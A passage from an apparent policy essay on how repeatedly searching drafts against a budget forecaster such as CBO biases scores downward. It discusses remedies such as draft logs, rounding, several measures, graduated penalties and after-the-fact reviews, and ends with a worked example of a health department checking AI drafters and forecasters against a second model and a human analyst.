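Less precise answers make this much harder. If the forecaster says only whether each draft is under the limit, the drafter can't learn from a "no" which wording helped. A drafter who stops at the first "yes" is in effect working through a list, and 20 attempts would make the result look at most about $19 billion too cheap on average. Statisticians who study reused test data have the same concern, because each exact answer reveals something about the errors in that particular data.

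CBO's private estimates help committees catch drafting mistakes, and these restrictions make that harder. A committee that hears only "over the limit" can't know whether its bill needs a small change or should be abandoned. Restrictions also do little to stop a drafter who understands the model, as the British Treasury did in March 2025.

Limiting the search for the best-scoring draft conflicts with transparency. Brady supports the CBO Show Your Work Act, a bill that would make CBO publish enough about its data and models for outsiders to replicate its estimates. That would help expose mistakes, but it would also let drafters run the model privately as many times as they liked.

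A budget office could limit this by keeping the details of its final check secret until the drafting is over, including which forecaster will do it and what data they will use. It would be better to publish the rules themselves, because otherwise nobody could check whether the office treats both parties' bills alike, and well-connected drafters would probably learn the rules anyway. Schools similarly publish the syllabus but hold back the exam questions until the day. Once the decision is made, the office can publish the details of the check too.

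A public log of drafts and their scores would also show readers how many versions a bill had been through. They would have more reason to doubt the score of a fortieth version than that of a first. They could see which ideas drafters had dropped and challenge the estimates that led them to do so. Parts of the British record from March 2025 already work like this.

The main risks are that politicians would stop asking for estimates of unpopular ideas, or would test them on a private AI system that keeps no public record. Publishing the log after the vote would reduce the first risk but not the second. An organisation that runs its own AI advisor is in a better position because its software can record every draft automatically.

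### Changing what the score measures

Scoring drafts on several measures means fewer will score well by luck. If the errors on two measures are independent and normally distributed, 16 percent of drafts will look better than they are by at least one standard deviation on the first measure, but only 2.5 percent will on both. In practice the errors will usually be related, so the benefit will be smaller.

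A common objection to publishing several estimates is that people will quote whichever number they like. Brady reports that the federal loans and guarantees expected for 2025 would cost the government $2.4 billion over their lifetime by the official method, and $65.2 billion by a method that estimates what private lenders would charge for taking the same risks. A supporter of the loans will prefer the first figure, but publishing only one would hide a useful difference. The rule's number should be chosen before drafting begins, and the others published alongside it. The Senate's change of baseline was controversial largely because it came when a particular bill depended on it.

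Gradual penalties would make the exact score less important. Under a sharp limit of $100 billion, lowering a bill's score from $101 billion to $99 billion turns a failing bill into a passing one. If the rule instead required sponsors to find 50 cents of savings elsewhere for every dollar above $90 billion, the same reduction would save them only $1 billion in offsets. They would have less reason to look for a last-minute change that lowers the score, although they would gain something from gaming it at every level above $90 billion. Gradual penalties are hard to fit into a vote, which a bill either wins or loses, but easy to use when an official or a company compares options.

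The most direct way to deal with drafts that delay costs is to count costs after the budget window. The 75-year solvency test kept CLASS from opening. However, long-range forecasts are much less certain, and drafters can still use false end dates. A simpler alternative is to report what a programme would cost each year once it is fully running. That figure is the same whether the programme starts at once or in year three, and it doesn't require a forecast of the economy in 2060.

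### Checking laws after they pass

In April 2025 Representative Andy Barr introduced the *CBO Scoring Accountability Act* (2025), which would require CBO to publish a review of its estimates for each major law every year for the first ten years after the law passed. CBO would have to explain any provision whose cost or revenue differed from the estimate by 10 percent or more. A law would count as major if it involved mandatory spending or revenue of at least 0.25 percent of GDP in a year.

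The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *New Legislation Seeks Greater Accountability for CBO's Estimates* supports the bill and cites the electric vehicle tax credits in a 2022 law. The original estimate was about $14 billion over ten years, while later ones ranged from about $200 billion to $400 billion. Part of the increase came from a Treasury decision that let leased cars qualify more easily. A review would help show how much of the error came from the forecast and how much from officials' later decisions.

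The 10 percent threshold is probably too strict for small or unusual provisions, where even a good forecast could easily miss by more. Reviewers can count how much the government paid for electric cars, but a law's effect on the budget also depends on how people would have behaved without it, which reviewers can't observe. Most importantly, reviews cover only laws that passed, so they miss any good proposal that failed because of an overestimate.

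Reviews would be more informative if they were paired with a log of drafts. If searching makes scores too favourable, laws that went through many private estimates should exceed their scored costs by more than laws CBO estimated only once. Nobody can test this while the number of private estimates is secret.

Brady also mentions a Republican proposal to require a new vote on some programmes when their spending exceeds CBO's estimate by a set percentage. This would give drafters a reason to want a realistic score, because one that was too low would put the programme at risk later. But it could also force a vote on food stamps during a recession, when spending rises because more people need help.

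### Estimating options nobody proposed

Only estimates for missing options can directly address the problem in the bridge example. The Dutch planning agencies already publish such estimates before elections, and CBO regularly publishes options for reducing the deficit.

Somebody still has to choose what goes on the list, and a published list can narrow people's thinking. AI makes a much longer list practical. Re-estimating some abandoned drafts could also help, since a forecaster's worst overestimates are likely to be among them. That requires a record of those drafts and a forecaster who didn't make the original estimates.

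### A worked protocol for an AI advisor

Suppose a state health department wants to provide regular care to 30,000 more people in rural areas and plans to use AI systems to find the cheapest way to do it.

Before anyone starts drafting, the department decides to compare designs by their total cost over the first ten years of full operation, so delaying the start doesn't improve a design's score. It sets no spending limit, and every dollar counts the same. Officials then ask an AI system to find designs that would score well without helping patients. It finds that a design could count a single phone call as regular care, so they change the definition to at least two appointments a year. They publish the rules and agree not to change them during the comparison.

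Three teams, each with an AI drafter, get 20 estimates apiece from a forecaster that uses a different model from the drafters. While the teams are working, the forecaster rounds costs to the nearest $5 million, and the software records every draft and its exact estimate. The teams produce 60 drafts using five approaches. The department sends the cheapest draft of each approach, rather than just the cheapest few overall, to a second forecaster, which uses another model and hasn't been given the first estimates.

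| Approach | Number of drafts | First estimate of the cheapest draft | Second estimate of the same draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to existing clinics | 26 | $88 million | $106 million |
| Video appointments | 18 | $91 million | $104 million |
| Visiting nurses | 9 | $97 million | $109 million |
| Mobile clinics | 4 | $112 million | $95 million |
| New clinic buildings | 3 | $131 million | $134 million |

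If the department had relied on the first forecaster, it would have chosen the grants and expected to pay $88 million. The teams had written 26 versions of the grant design, so it isn't surprising that the lowest estimate among them was too low. They had given up on mobile clinics after four drafts because the estimates were high.

Mobile clinics now look cheapest, but the department has again picked the lowest of five estimates. If the second forecaster's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of $8 million, picking the lowest could make the winner look too cheap by up to about $9 million on average, as much as its lead over video appointments. The department therefore asks a human analyst, who hasn't seen any of the numbers, to estimate the cost of those two designs. The analyst puts mobile clinics at $99 million and video appointments at $105 million, and also reads both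 plans to check that they would provide the care the department wants.

The department chooses mobile clinics and budgets $99 million. It publishes the log, including the abandoned drafts, and tries video appointments in two counties to gather some evidence on the runner-up. Two years later, it compares the actual costs of both with all three estimates. If mobile clinics cost much more than expected, the trial will help it decide whether to switch.
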